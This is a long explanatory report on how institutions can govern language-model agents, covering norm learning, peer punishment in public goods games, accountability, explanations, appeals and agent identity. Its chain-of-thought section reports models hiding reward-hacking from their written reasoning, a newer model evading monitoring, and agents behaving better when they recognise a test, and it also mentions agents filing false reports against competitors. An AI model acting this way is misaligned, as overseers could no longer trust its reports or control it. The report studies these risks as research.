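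Before the newcomer acts, a component called a normative module has the language model predict whether the community and each chieftain would criticise an action. The module gives more weight to chieftains whose judgements match the community's. If Chieftain Ophilia calls for apples but the neighbours criticise apple-pickers, Ophilia loses influence over the newcomer's choices.

In one test, the only chieftain called for apples and everyone else ignored her. With five other residents, the newcomer with the module almost entirely stopped picking apples, while an ordinary agent kept picking them despite the criticism. In another test, the residents followed one of several chieftains. The newcomer with the module chose that chieftain's fruit at least 90% of the time in every setting, while the ordinary agent often did not. Sarkar and colleagues ran each setting only three times. They also designed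 the module to look for an authority among named candidates, and most groups don't give newcomers such a list.

In *Reading the Room*, Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026) tested newcomers that had no chieftain to follow. Their agents debated difficult exam questions and shared their reasoning only with those that followed a hidden norm, such as replacing "because" with the invented word "brimble". A newcomer that broke it received the reply "No response." Newcomers that remembered the last ten debates but had no normative module rarely learned the norm, even with a Claude Sonnet model, and their accuracy stayed below 30%. Several kinds of module helped, but the results varied greatly with the norm and the model.

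The newcomers also copied too much. In one test, the real norm was to include a particular symbol, but the other agents also happened to use a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish". One newcomer's description of the rule required all four. This continued even when the researchers penalised it. Wynn and colleagues note that children also imitate unnecessary actions, but do it less when the action is costly or has another explanation.

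A larger test gave similarly mixed results. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) put newcomer agents in simulated places such as cafés and shops, each with one of 50 arbitrary norms, such as not using a certain exit or queuing in a zigzag. The newcomer had 200 steps to explore and observe others, with a red X appearing on anyone who broke the norm. The newcomer then had to complete tasks in new situations without further feedback. The shortest route always broke the norm, so an agent that ignored the norm would fail. The best of seven language models completed the task without a violation in 55.3% of tests.

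The models sometimes changed their behaviour after being sanctioned themselves, but they learned little from seeing others sanctioned or from watching others comply. Additional training helped somewhat overall but hardly improved their learning from others. This seriously limits any institution that relies on deterrence by example. If a marketplace publicly suspends one seller, the other sellers' agents may learn nothing from it, and each may have to break the rule once before it complies.

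### The human benchmark for peer punishment

A newcomer that understands a norm may still leave punishment to others. The standard way to study this in people is the public goods game, which the economists Ernst Fehr and Simon Gächter used in well-known experiments. In a common version, four players each receive 20 tokens per round for ten rounds and decide how many to put in a shared pot. Each token in the pot returns 0.4 tokens to every player. If everyone contributes everything, each player ends the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if nobody contributes. But a player who contributes nothing while the other three contribute everything ends with 44.

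In the version with punishment, players see one another's contributions and can then pay 1 token to remove 3 from someone else. A player saves 12 tokens by contributing nothing instead of 20, so a punishment of 15 tokens makes free-riding unprofitable. This costs the other three players 5 tokens in total, or one or two each if they share the cost. Without punishment, people typically start by contributing about half of their tokens and give less as the game goes on. In the final round, contributions average 15.2 tokens with punishment, compared with 3.0 without it.

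Teo (2026), in *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games*, ran this game with six sizes of the open model Qwen 2.5, from 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters. At every size, final-round contributions were 0.25 to 2.32 tokens lower with punishment than without it. Three of the models tended to punish the most generous players, which defeats the purpose of punishment. The largest model tended to punish low contributors, but its contributions didn't rise either. Teo found almost no sign of retaliation, as being punished in one round did not predict punishing others in the next.

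Renaming the punishment a "deduction", a "fee" or "points" had no consistent effect. In one of the 16 combinations of model size and wording, contributions were about half a token higher than without punishment, which is tiny compared with the human increase. The results on who got punished are less certain, because they changed with both wording and model size, and because Teo's software recorded any reply it couldn't parse as no punishment.

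Bin Tareaf (2026), in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*, ran essentially the same game with a wider range of open models. The option to punish significantly lowered final-round contributions in four of the nine models that allowed a comparison, in one case by 53% of the endowment. The models that spent the most on punishment also had the largest falls in contributions. Two models never punished anyone, and their contributions stayed the same.

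Punishment had less room to raise contributions in these experiments than it does among people. Without punishment, human contributions fall to about 3 tokens, while Teo's models still contributed between 8 and 16 in the last round. Four of Bin Tareaf's models were already contributing at least 97% of their tokens. This helps to explain why punishment produced no large gain, but not why contributions fell.

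Some models have used punishment more successfully in other games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* (2026), a review, describes an experiment in which agents could donate resources to one another or spend them on punishing others. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agents punished sparingly and scored somewhat higher than they did without the option, but Gemini 1.5 Flash agents punished so much that they lost resources. In another experiment, agents developed "metanorms", punishing those who failed to punish cheats. But peer punishment can also support a bad norm. When the researchers prompted agents to be highly bold and vengeful, two of ten runs ended with almost all agents cheating and those that punished cheats being punished for it.

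### Agents that choose their institution

The players in those public goods games could not choose their rules. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), agents chose in each of 15 rounds between a group with sanctions and a group without. Seven copies of the same model played together, with 20 tokens each to contribute or keep. In the sanctioning group, an agent could spend 1 token to reduce another member's tokens by 3 or to reward it with 1. In a 2006 experiment by Gürerk and colleagues, which inspired the design, nearly all the human players eventually moved to the sanctioning group.

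| Players | Mean contribution (out of 20) | Chose the sanctioning group | Contributed 5 tokens or fewer | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans (2006) | 18.3 | 92.9% by the end | Close to 0% by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 99.6% | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 97.5% | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 100% | 0% | 0.71 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 47.6% | 51.4% | 0.08 |
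| o1-mini | 5.4 | 28.0% | 69.3% | 0.60 |

The last three rows show reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The o1 models often avoided the sanctioning group and free-rode. One explanation generated by o1-mini was that nothing in the group without sanctions enforced cooperation, so contributing nothing would maximise its own payoff. The medium-effort o3-mini, by contrast, always joined the sanctioning group and never free-rode, but it kept contributing about half of its tokens whatever happened. The figures for o1-preview come from a single run.

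All the language models rewarded more than they punished, whereas people mostly punished. This makes it doubtful that the sanctions caused the cooperation. GPT-4o contributed fairly steadily while punishing almost nobody, and it might have contributed just as much in a group without sanctions. Because each model chose its own group, the experiment can't separate the effect of the sanctions from the tendencies of the models that chose them.

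Agents may not think to create peer punishment. In *Internal vs. External*, Niranjani, Kumar and Tan (2026) let groups of six agents propose and vote on their own rules. None of the 30 groups proposed that members pay to punish one another, although the public goods version of the game already allowed it. The groups mostly preferred minimum contributions and appeals to fairness, but they sometimes adopted a penalty, such as a 5% charge for contributing too little. A separate automated search for good rules did find peer punishment. In the public goods game, groups that had to follow the rules it found scored 0.47 on the researchers' measure of stability, compared with 0.38 for groups that wrote their own.

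### A shared resource with hidden payoffs

In all of these public goods games, the agents are told exactly how payoffs work. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues withheld this information in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (AAMAS 2026). Their agents fished from a shared lake and had to learn the effects of their choices from the results. In each round, they chose how much effort to put into fishing and could give up some of their own payoff to punish another agent. They also saw how well some of the others had done, proposed norms for the group and voted on them. A run ended when the stock collapsed, when an agent starved or after 50 rounds.

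The researchers first tried the design with simple programs instead of language models. When they switched off punishment after 15 rounds, cooperation declined and the fish ran out sooner, as studies of people would predict. They didn't repeat this test with language models, so the experiment can't show whether punishment helped those models.

Agreeing on a norm did help groups last longer. With three of the models, Gupta and colleagues removed the vote, the information about how others had done, or both. Groups lasted 27 rounds on average with only the vote, 18 with only the information, and 16 with neither. The vote gave the agents a common standard for deciding how much to fish and whom to punish. This fits Hadfield and Weingast's emphasis on a shared classification, although the agents may simply have followed the announced norm without any threat of punishment.

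DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, lasted significantly longer than all six other models when fish were plentiful, but had no significant advantage when fish were scarce. Its success counts against the idea that reasoning always undermines cooperation.

### Why the experiments disagree

Some of the disagreement comes from differences between the models. The Claude and Gemini agents in the donation game had the same option to punish but used it very differently, so a result such as Teo's, from one family of models, may not hold for another. The models in the public goods experiments all date from 2025 or earlier, so the results are little evidence of how the strongest current models would behave.

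The wording of the prompt also affects how agents behave. *Communication Enables Cooperation in LLM Agents* (2025) gave players in a punishment game the "sole objective" of maximising their personal score, while Piedrahita and colleagues deliberately gave no goal. An agent that free-rides under the first prompt may only be following instructions. Even irrelevant changes can have large effects. In a different cooperation game, Bin Tareaf found that swapping the order of two actions in the prompt reduced one model's cooperation by 58 percentage points. Telling another model to think step by step reduced its cooperation by 99 points.

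Visible payoffs create a further problem, because the models have probably read about these games. *In Search of Machine Normativity* points out that an agent told it is playing a public goods game is likely to recognise it. Its choices may then reflect what it has read about human players. Bin Tareaf checked for this in a bargaining game in which one player proposes how to split 100 points and the other accepts or rejects the offer. Rejecting normally earns the second player nothing, but in a modified version it earned 40 points, so that player should have rejected any lower offer. Only one of the 12 models did this consistently. Hiding the payoffs, as Gupta and colleagues did, makes it harder for a model to rely on a remembered result, but also makes the outcome harder to compare with Fehr and Gächter's.

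Letting agents choose an institution affects the results because those that join a sanctioning group may already be inclined to cooperate. Piedrahita and colleagues also let agents give rewards, which the models preferred, while Teo and Bin Tareaf offered only punishment. A fair test would give the same models the same prompt and compare four groups, with punishment only, rewards only, both or neither. Researchers would assign some agents to a group and let others choose.

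### Incentives alone, or agents that understand norms

Designers disagree about whether agents need to understand norms. Some think it is enough to reward agents for following the rules and penalize them for breaking them. Köster and colleagues' agents, for example, had no concept of a rule, but they learned to avoid taboo berries because eating them led to punishment. A designer who relies on incentives needs to know only how an agent responds to rewards and penalties, which the designer can change without access to the model.

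On this view, peer punishment is often unnecessary. Hyland-Wood and colleagues describe a simulated marketplace of 18 agents in which a mediator that guaranteed both sides of each trade worked better than costly sanctions or a court. In another comparison they cite, contracts and mediation sustained much more cooperation than repeated dealings or reputation. A marketplace can hold the buyer's payment until the goods arrive, so the trade can work even if neither agent has adopted the norm against cheating.

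Other researchers want agents to have "normative competence". Sarkar and colleagues define this as the ability to recognise and reason about a group's norms and institutions, comply with them and help enforce them. *Reading the Room* argues that human norms are too numerous, local and changeable to list in advance, and that people often enforce them through silence or exclusion without naming the rule. A care robot, for example, can't look up where residents of a particular home like to queue. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) adds that agents built to satisfy individual preferences are likely to ignore or abuse such norms.

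Fixed incentives can also outlast their purpose. The automated search in Niranjani and colleagues' experiment produced the rules "contribute 10 tokens" and "punish non-contributors" for a game in which contributions grew by half. When the researchers changed the game so that contributions shrank by a quarter, the same rules forced agents to destroy value and gave the worst results of the three methods tested. Groups that wrote their own rules adapted to the change. An agent that understood the purpose of the punishment might have seen that punishing non-contributors no longer made sense.

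But an agent can understand a norm without being motivated to follow it. Some of the marketing agents that filed false reports did so to get rid of competitors, and a better understanding of the norms would have made their accusations more convincing. Sarkar and colleagues acknowledge that agents able to reason about institutions might learn to manipulate them. Agents that are competent at understanding norms therefore still need incentives to follow them, and so far language-model agents have limited competence.

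How much agents need to learn and enforce norms themselves depends on where they work. An online marketplace can publish its rules and have software enforce them, as in the Cournot experiment, where penalties and notices reduced collusion among models with no special training in norms. In a care home or on a road, most norms are unwritten and the other participants are people. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ask what happens if large numbers of machines, such as self-driving cars, enter a human group and ignore its silly rules. People might then have fewer chances to see whether others still enforce norms. An agent that only avoids penalties would have no reason to help with enforcement, because it could follow every rule without ever punishing anyone.

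Sellers have unwritten habits even in a marketplace with published rules. If most successful listings exaggerate battery life, a new seller's agent that copies other sellers will exaggerate too. To avoid this, the agent would have to notice that the marketplace suspends sellers for exaggerating, but the models in NormGym were bad at learning from other agents' sanctions.

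## Giving an account, judging it and hearing appeals

Before a marketplace suspends a seller, it should find out what happened and hear the seller's side. Suppose a headphone manufacturer corrects its data sheet on a Monday, reducing the stated battery life from twenty hours to twelve. On Thursday, a buyer orders a pair from a listing that still promises twenty hours, and complains when they last only twelve. The seller's agent replies that it knew about the correction but was waiting for the manufacturer to confirm it. The marketplace has to decide whether to believe this and what to do if it doesn't.

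### Who owes an explanation to whom

The battery-life norm, as encoded earlier, forbids sellers to publish a figure higher than the one on the data sheet, but it doesn't specify to whom they owe this duty. *Sociotechnical Systems and Ethics in the Large* (Chopra and Singh, 2018) bases accountability on one party's standing to expect certain behaviour from another. On this view, a norm makes someone accountable only if it is directed, meaning that one identifiable party owes the duty to another.

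In *Autonomous Agents and Ethical Multiagent Systems*, Singh gives "X will arrive before Y" as an example of a rule that makes nobody accountable. Suppose X is a courier bringing a spare part and Y is the technician who will fit it. If the technician arrives at ten and the courier at eleven, the rule is broken, but the courier may have been late or the technician early, and neither owes anyone an explanation. Software could enforce the order, for example by keeping the technician's job locked until the courier checks in, but there would still be nobody to question if the software failed.

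Singh's solution is for someone to make a commitment to a third party, in this case the customer. Whoever makes the commitment has to answer for what happened. If the courier made it, the courier has to explain the delay and might mention a closed road. If the technician made it, the technician should have waited. If the shop that booked them both made it, the shop has to explain why it didn't get either of them to change their plans.

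The marketplace can direct its norm to buyers by making sellers owe them an accurate figure, which entitles the buyer of the headphones to an explanation. If sellers owe accuracy only to the marketplace, the buyer can complain, but the marketplace decides whether to question the seller. That may work better for breaches such as collusion, which can cost thousands of buyers a small amount each, because a seller could hardly answer every buyer separately.

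Demanding an explanation is different from assigning blame. Chopra and Singh give the example of a nurse who must not give a patient a controlled drug without a prescription and may lose a bonus for doing so. In their view, accountability is more than the threat of this penalty, so a nurse who loses the bonus still has to explain, and may have a good reason, such as that the patient was dying. They also discuss a lender whose algorithm turns down creditworthy black applicants. A regulator investigates and finds that the lender broke no rule and was not negligent. The lender is accountable but not to blame, and the regulator can still change the rules.

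### Accepting a duty before answering for it

The seller might object that it never took on this duty, or that the marketplace made it impossible to fulfil. Baldoni, Baroglio and colleagues (2018), in *Computational Accountability in MAS Organizations with ADOPT*, use an example to show how hard such disputes are to settle afterwards. Carol hires Bob to fill the cracks in old walls and Alice to paint the walls white. Bob uses a dark filler because he has an open tin and nobody has told him not to. Alice then needs twice as much paint as she expected and can't do a good job on the agreed terms. She has not kept her commitment, but it is hard to say whether she, Bob or Carol should answer for it.

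Baldoni and colleagues propose five principles for having the parties agree on the conditions in advance. Accountability applies within a single organisation, and an agent can join only by taking on a role. Before accepting the role, the agent must know what powers it gives. The agent answers only for goals it has explicitly accepted. It can state what it needs to achieve a goal, and the organisation can accept or reject these terms.

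The result is a pair of commitments. Baldoni and colleagues write C(x, y, p, q) when x commits to y to bring about q if p holds. Once the two sides agree, the organisation owes the agent the things it asked for, and the agent's own commitment is

C(agent, organisation, provisions supplied, goal achieved)

If Alice had asked for light-coloured walls and Carol had agreed, Carol would have had to answer for the dark ones. An agent that asks for too little takes a risk. By stating its needs, it has declared the goal possible, so it is accountable for the failure if the goal turns out to be impossible.

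On the marketplace, a seller's agent might agree to keep battery figures up to date, provided that the marketplace forwards every correction within a day. If the marketplace failed to do so, it would be at fault. This arrangement works only if agents know what they can do, as Baldoni and colleagues assume. But a language-model agent may agree to a task it can't perform, so the operator should probably approve the terms. Their scheme also covers only goals an agent should achieve, and leaves the duty not to harm others for future work. The marketplace therefore has to express "do not mislead buyers" as a positive task, such as matching each figure to the data sheet.

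### Keeping records and answering questions

Cranefield, Oren and Vasconcelos, in *Accountability for Practical Reasoning Agents*, describe what an agent needs to take part in such a process. It has to be aware of others' expectations, including that they may question and sanction it for poor performance. It has to keep enough information about its past decisions to answer for them. Because one answer rarely settles a dispute, it also has to be able to argue, defending its plans and challenging claims about them. It must be able to revise its own reasoning, for example by replacing the plan that caused the failure. If its actions affect people, it also has to know which values matter to them and take these into account.

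They define answerability as a limited obligation. The parties agree on a language for questions, which questions are allowed, how far back they can reach and how quickly the agent must reply. A valid reply must follow from the agent's record, and at least some of the reasons in it must be necessary. For example, the panel might ask why the listing still promised twenty hours on Wednesday. "The seller has 4,000 listings" may be true, but on its own it isn't a valid reply if deleting it from the record would leave the answer unchanged.

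Cranefield and Oren (2026) argue in *Designing for Accountable Agents* that the record should cover what the agent knew at each decision, the options it considered, its reasons for choosing one and the results. They leave open how detailed the record should be, and note that an agent working for several clients may have to protect each client's privacy. A person can't read the whole record, so the agent has to select what to present, and the questioner can then ask for more.

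Their fictional example of an earthquake relief operation shows how questioning can lead to a change in a norm. A human operator asks a supply robot why a delivery was hours late. The robot explains that it gave way to a rescue robot and then met an obstacle that was not on its map. The operator asks why it didn't request a new map. A norm allowed such requests only if the current map was at least a day old, and this one was two hours old. No robot had done anything wrong, so the operator changes the norm.

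These researchers designed their earlier definition of a valid reply for programs that choose among explicit plans. When such a program records the conditions it checked, it records how it made the decision. A language model's written reasoning may not show how it made the decision, because the model can write one reason and act on another.

### What an agent's explanation is worth

A model's chain of thought is the reasoning it writes before its answer, and it is considered faithful if it reflects what actually drove the answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) tested the faithfulness of 12 open-weight models on 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer that somebody else favoured. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model acknowledged the hint in 39.7% to 89.9% of cases, depending on the model. Chen and colleagues (2025) used the same kinds of hints and found rates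 of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

A keyword search in Young's study found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the final answers. Nobody had asked the models to explain themselves in the final answer, so this is only indirect evidence of how an agent would reply to a complaint. But it suggests that a panel should ask for the reasoning the agent wrote at the time, as well as its later explanation.

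A result from Chen and colleagues is more worrying for a marketplace. When training rewarded models for exploiting hints, they learned to do so but mentioned it in their chains of thought less than 2% of the time. An agent trained to increase sales might similarly learn that false figures increase sales but not mention this in its chain of thought.

Explanations can still be informative. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tested whether a model's explanation of one decision helps others predict its behaviour in similar cases. This test is closer to what a panel needs than one with planted hints, because the panel wants to know how the agent will respond to the next correction. Explanations improved predictions for every model tested, by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points. But even for the best models, they corrected only about a third of the predictions that would otherwise have been wrong.

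An explanation can also change between runs, even with the same model and input. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) therefore argues against treating a single run as conclusive. If the seller's agent mentions waiting for confirmation in two runs out of ten and gives other reasons in the rest, the panel should give the agent's original reply little weight.

Newer models may make this evidence less useful. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra, the model is better than its predecessor at controlling its chain of thought and less likely to include incriminating information in it. This finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI told the model to evade monitoring. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) reports that no leading developer publishes a comprehensive set of faithfulness tests. It also notes that developers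 have reasons to keep raw chains of thought private, such as preventing competitors from training on them. A seller may therefore be unable to show the panel its own agent's reasoning.

Davies and Bearman warn that penalising a model in training for what it writes in its chain of thought can teach it to hide bad intentions without changing its behaviour. A marketplace could create similar pressure. If panels mainly punish sellers whose agents write "the higher figure sells better", operators will choose agents that do not write such things. It would be safer to penalise sellers for the false listing and use the agent's reasoning to work out what went wrong.

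### Checking the explanation against a log

A tamper-evident log is a more reliable record of what the agent did. Each entry contains a cryptographic fingerprint of the previous one, so altering an old entry creates a mismatch with the next. An operator could hide the change by rewriting every later entry too, unless the marketplace regularly stores a copy of the latest fingerprint.

Suppose the log shows that the seller's agent received the correction at 9:02 on Tuesday and opened the new data sheet a minute later. On Wednesday it changed the price of the headphones twice, but it corrected the battery figure only on Friday, after the complaint. The agent therefore can't claim that it never received the correction or had no access to the listing. But the log doesn't show why the agent didn't correct the figure sooner. Even a tamper-evident log may omit events or contain entries that were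 false when they were written. If the log includes the agent's chain of thought, the panel can be sure that the agent didn't invent this reasoning after the complaint, but not that it reflects how the agent actually made its decisions.

Chopra and Singh argue that the ability to trace actions is neither necessary nor sufficient for accountability. A hospital is accountable for the loss of a patient's private data even if nobody can trace the attacker. If Alice gets Bob to break a rule for her, she is still accountable, though she may not appear in even a perfect record of Bob's actions.

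The log also lets the panel test the agent's explanation. *Position* (2026), a paper on training language models to be consistent with themselves, describes a suitable method, in which researchers change the factors described as decisive in a model's chain of thought and check whether its behaviour changes as that reasoning implies. If the log contains the model version, the instructions and the inputs, the panel can give the same agent a series of invented corrections that vary in whether the manufacturer has confirmed them and whether they raise or lower the battery figure.

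If the agent was really waiting for confirmation, it should publish confirmed corrections promptly and hold back unconfirmed ones, whether the figure goes up or down. If it instead publishes unconfirmed increases within minutes and delays even confirmed reductions, the panel can reject the explanation without deciding whether the agent was lying. The panel should repeat each test several times, because the agent's behaviour may vary, and make the corrections look realistic, because an agent that recognises a test may behave better than usual.

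### Mistakes, justified exceptions and protests

Even if an agent broke a rule deliberately, it may have had a good reason. Slavkovik, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Disobedience in Normative Multi-Agent Systems*, a paper from the AAMAS conference on autonomous agents, define disobedience as intentional norm violation and distinguish four types. Together with unintentional breaches, this gives an institution five kinds of case:

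| Kind of breach | Example | What the institution does |
|---|---|---|
| Unintentional | A seller's agent never received the correction | Usually responds mildly, and improves its notices |
| Direct disobedience | A driverless taxi speeds on an empty road to save time | Imposes a sanction and checks whether its monitoring needs improvement |
| Justified exception | The taxi speeds because a passenger needs urgent medical care | Records the breach but waives or reduces the sanction |
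| Civil disobedience | Activists openly post banned images that teach breast self-examination | Imposes a sanction and passes the protest to those who review the rules |
| Trolling | A car's owner has it speed everywhere to show that fines don't matter to the rich | Imposes a sanction and ignores the breach when considering reform |

The framework separates observing a breach from classifying it and choosing a response. The monitor opens a case for every event it observes and works out which norms applied and whether the agent broke any. If information is missing, the institution first tries to complete the record. It then checks the agent's argument, which must be relevant, consistent with the agent's account of events and not contradicted by reliable evidence. If the argument justifies the breach and the enforcement policy allows a waiver, the institution can drop the sanction, but the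 breach stays on record. A marketplace that often waives the same rule can therefore see that the rule may need an exception.

Slavkovik and colleagues draw on the philosopher Bernard Gert to decide when breaking a rule is justified. In Gert's view, a violation is strongly justifiable if all impartial, reasonable agents would publicly allow it, and weakly justifiable if only some would. Other researchers they discuss think an agent has a duty to break a norm when following it would undermine the value the norm serves. Suppose a marketplace requires sellers to publish the manufacturer's battery figure, but a seller's own tests show the figure is far too high. Publishing the lower figure would break the rule but give buyers the accurate information the rule was meant to provide.

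The seller in the headphones case has no such argument. Its explanation failed the test, so the panel would treat the breach as direct disobedience, the default category for breaches that fit nowhere else. The panel can use this category without proving intent, which helps with language models, whose intentions are hard to establish. But it also means that an honest agent may receive a full sanction because it explains itself badly.

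Slavkovik and colleagues have not tested their framework, and a language-model agent could easily exploit some of its distinctions. An agent counts as civilly disobedient if it breaks a rule openly, gives an acceptable explanation, presents the breach as a protest and says it is willing to accept the sanction. Accepting a sanction is good evidence of sincerity in a person who risks losing an account or a job, but weaker evidence in an agent that loses nothing it values. An agent counts as a troll only if it gives no reason at all, so a troll can avoid the label by inventing a reason.

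The panel also has to choose a remedy. Cranefield and Oren adopt four kinds from research on public services: correcting the failure, compensating those it harmed, sanctioning whoever was responsible and preventing it from happening again. The seller has already corrected the listing, but it could refund everyone who ordered between Tuesday morning and Friday, and serve the seven-day suspension. Its operator could also set future corrections to publish automatically. Some of these remedies would make sense even if the seller had done nothing wrong. For example, if the marketplace had failed to forward the correction, the buyers would still have paid for batteries that lasted twenty hours.

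Cranefield and Oren warn that every failure can add another layer of bureaucracy, as university staff often complain. The marketplace might respond to one false listing by requiring all sellers to get approval for every change. It would be better to require this only of sellers that have shown they need the extra check.

### Appeals when the judge is a model

The disobedience framework assumes that the institution never makes mistakes, and Slavkovik and colleagues leave appeals to future work. A large marketplace could not afford a human panel for every complaint, so a language model would probably decide most of them. In a separate study that Young cites, three automated methods classified the same 10,276 cases by whether models had acknowledged hints. Their faithfulness rates differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. For hints based on somebody else's opinion, agreement between methods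 was as low as 0.06, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If a seller's case required a similar judgement, the outcome could depend on which method the marketplace had chosen.

A seller can't prepare an appeal without knowing what it is accused of, so the marketplace should send it the rule, the evidence, the judge's reasons and the version of the model that made the decision. But the judge is also a language model, and its stated reasons may be as unfaithful as the seller's. The appeal body can test them in the same way, for example by replacing the seller's name with that of a well-known brand or presenting the evidence in a different order. If the verdict changes, something other than the stated reasons must have influenced it.

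An appeal, like the second check on flagged sellers, is of little use if the new judge is a copy of the first. Even a different model can be swayed if it sees the original verdict. In Young's experiment, models often adopted an answer suggested by somebody else, and they acknowledged the suggestion in only 53.9% of those cases. The original verdict is a suggestion of this kind, so the second judge should reach its own conclusion from the evidence before seeing that verdict.

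An appeal may need more than a second reading of the same file. If the file wrongly shows that the correction arrived on Tuesday, even a perfect judge will get the case wrong on appeal. The seller has to be able to submit new evidence and challenge the existing evidence, and the appeal body needs the power to overturn the verdict. A seven-day suspension will end before a ten-day appeal does, so the marketplace should either decide faster or delay the suspension when waiting would not put buyers at risk.

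Some appeals should reach a person who did not choose or configure the first judge. Sending them all to a person would be impractical, because a language-model agent can appeal against every decision with almost no effort or expense. The marketplace could charge a deposit and return it if the appeal succeeds, but this might deter small sellers with good cases. It could instead let another model hear appeals against minor penalties and guarantee a human hearing for long suspensions and permanent removal.

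Some sellers will not appeal. In the earlier example of 10,000 sellers, a model flagged 303 that had done nothing wrong. If the marketplace punished everyone the model flagged and only half of those 303 appealed, about 150 innocent sellers would stay punished, however good the appeal process was. People should therefore also review a random sample of decisions that nobody has challenged.

The judge may also have to give an account. In the earthquake example, the operator tried to keep the maps up to date by having the drones fly more often and postponing their maintenance. A few days later, several drones stopped working. A supervisor questioned the operator, found that they had not consulted a maintenance technician, and made this compulsory from then on. When the judge is a model, one faulty instruction can affect thousands of cases. If the seller of the headphones wins its appeal because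 the judge misread the dates in the log, the marketplace should also reopen every other case in which the judge relied on those dates.

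## Tying each agent to someone who answers for it

Even a fair verdict achieves little if the seller can quickly return under another name. People can't easily do this because they can't swap their fingerprints or their circle of acquaintances. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, call this difficulty "identity friction" and note that software lacks it. A sanctioned agent can copy itself and obtain new credentials, much as the owners of an indebted firm may close it and continue its business through a "phoenix company". Any institution that relies on fines, suspensions or reputation therefore has to create this friction artificially.

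### How a new name cancels a fine

Suppose a seller earns an extra 200 euros a week by exaggerating battery life, and the marketplace has a 50% chance each week of catching it and fining it 500 euros. The expected fine is 250 euros a week, so the seller does better by being honest. But if the marketplace only sends a bill, the seller can ignore it, abandon the account and open another for 20 euros. Getting caught then costs 20 euros whether the fine is 500 or 5,000 euros, and exaggerating earns the seller an extra 190 euros a week on average.

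Let c be the cost of a new identity and D whatever the seller forfeits by abandoning the old one, such as a deposit. A seller that gets caught pays the fine S or walks away, whichever is cheaper, so the deterrence condition becomes

p · min(S, c + D) ≥ Δπ

In this example, c + D must be at least 400 euros, so a deposit of 380 is just enough. If the marketplace caught only 10% of offences, it would need a deposit of 1,980 euros and a fine of at least 2,000.

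A good rating can serve the same purpose as a deposit if it brings in enough future sales. But a new seller has no rating to lose, and a seller with a bad rating gains by starting again. In Ye and Steinhardt's escalating system, for example, an agent that had ruined its reputation with false reports could restore it immediately by opening a new account.

An operator can also run many identities at once, which security researchers call a Sybil attack. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a man who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating songs and streaming them through fake accounts. On the marketplace, one operator with thirty accounts could praise its own listings and report a competitor thirty times.

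### What an identifier should follow

The obvious remedy is a persistent identifier, but it is less clear what the identifier should be attached to. Chan and colleagues propose identifying each agent instance, a single running copy with its own user, memory, tools and history. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) also recommends identifiers that distinguish otherwise identical copies. If a thousand merchants use the same model and one merchant's agent lies, investigators can then find that agent. They can also trace the helpers that an agent creates to carry out parts of a harmful task. Login tokens don't let investigators trace agents across different services, and internet addresses can change or be shared by several users.

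An instance identifier doesn't prevent re-entry, though, because the operator can shut down one instance and start another. Identifying the code doesn't prevent it either. *Binding Agent ID* (2025) describes a prototype that treats the program file as the identity and proves cryptographically that this program ran. The proof stops anyone from substituting different code behind an approved name, but an operator could presumably get a new identity by editing one line. The prototype therefore also ties the code to an operator, whose identity it checks with biometrics.

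Chan and colleagues call this link to a person or company identity binding. Somebody first verifies who the operator is, then connects that identity to the agent or its actions. The operator's name need not be public. Anyone can read a car's number plate, for example, but a witness to an accident usually needs the authorities to find the owner.

Once the marketplace knows the operator, it can transfer an unpaid fine to the operator's next account. Leibo and colleagues suggest barring sanctioned operators from creating new agents or requiring their new agents to start on probation. This spares honest newcomers the probation that a marketplace would have to impose on every new seller if it couldn't identify operators.

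An agent's record can also last too long. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, ask whether an agent that once broke a contract by accident should stay on a blacklist forever. They cite theoretical work in which erasing records helps some traders, or keeps trade from concentrating on a few agents with long, favourable histories. But cooperation may collapse if agents can falsify their own records. They also raise the possibility of a market in reputations. This could reward good conduct, since a respected account would have resale value, but a fraudster could buy one and post false listings until its good name was gone.

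### Registration and the duty to check

A buyer who wants to sue needs a defendant's name and address. In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) observes that companies already register an address and someone authorised to receive legal papers, so a claimant doesn't have to track down the shareholders. Hadfield wants a similar public register for autonomous agents.

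The agents available in mid-2025 hardly needed a system linking them to a responsible person. OpenAI's Operator, for example, couldn't buy groceries until the user entered a name and card details. But Hadfield considers an agent told to turn $100,000 into $1 million on a retail platform within a few months. It might sign supply contracts, rent warehouse space and hire people, and a supplier it failed to pay might not know whose agent it was. At the time of Hadfield's paper, the United States had no registration regime specifically for AI, while China registered algorithms and chatbots.

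Hadfield proposes enforcing registration through the agent's trading partners. Employers already face penalties if they don't check that a new employee may work in the country, and banks face them if they open an account for an unregistered business. If suppliers had a similar duty to check an agent's registration, revoking it would act as an "off-switch". The authorities wouldn't have to find and delete every copy, because nobody could lawfully deal with the agent. Revocation would work quickly only if suppliers checked at every transaction, since a supplier that checked only in January wouldn't notice a revocation in March.

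Private registers can manage relations among their own members, but Hadfield argues that only a public register can cover third parties. A marketplace can keep a suspended seller off its own site, for instance, but it can't stop the seller from moving to a competitor.

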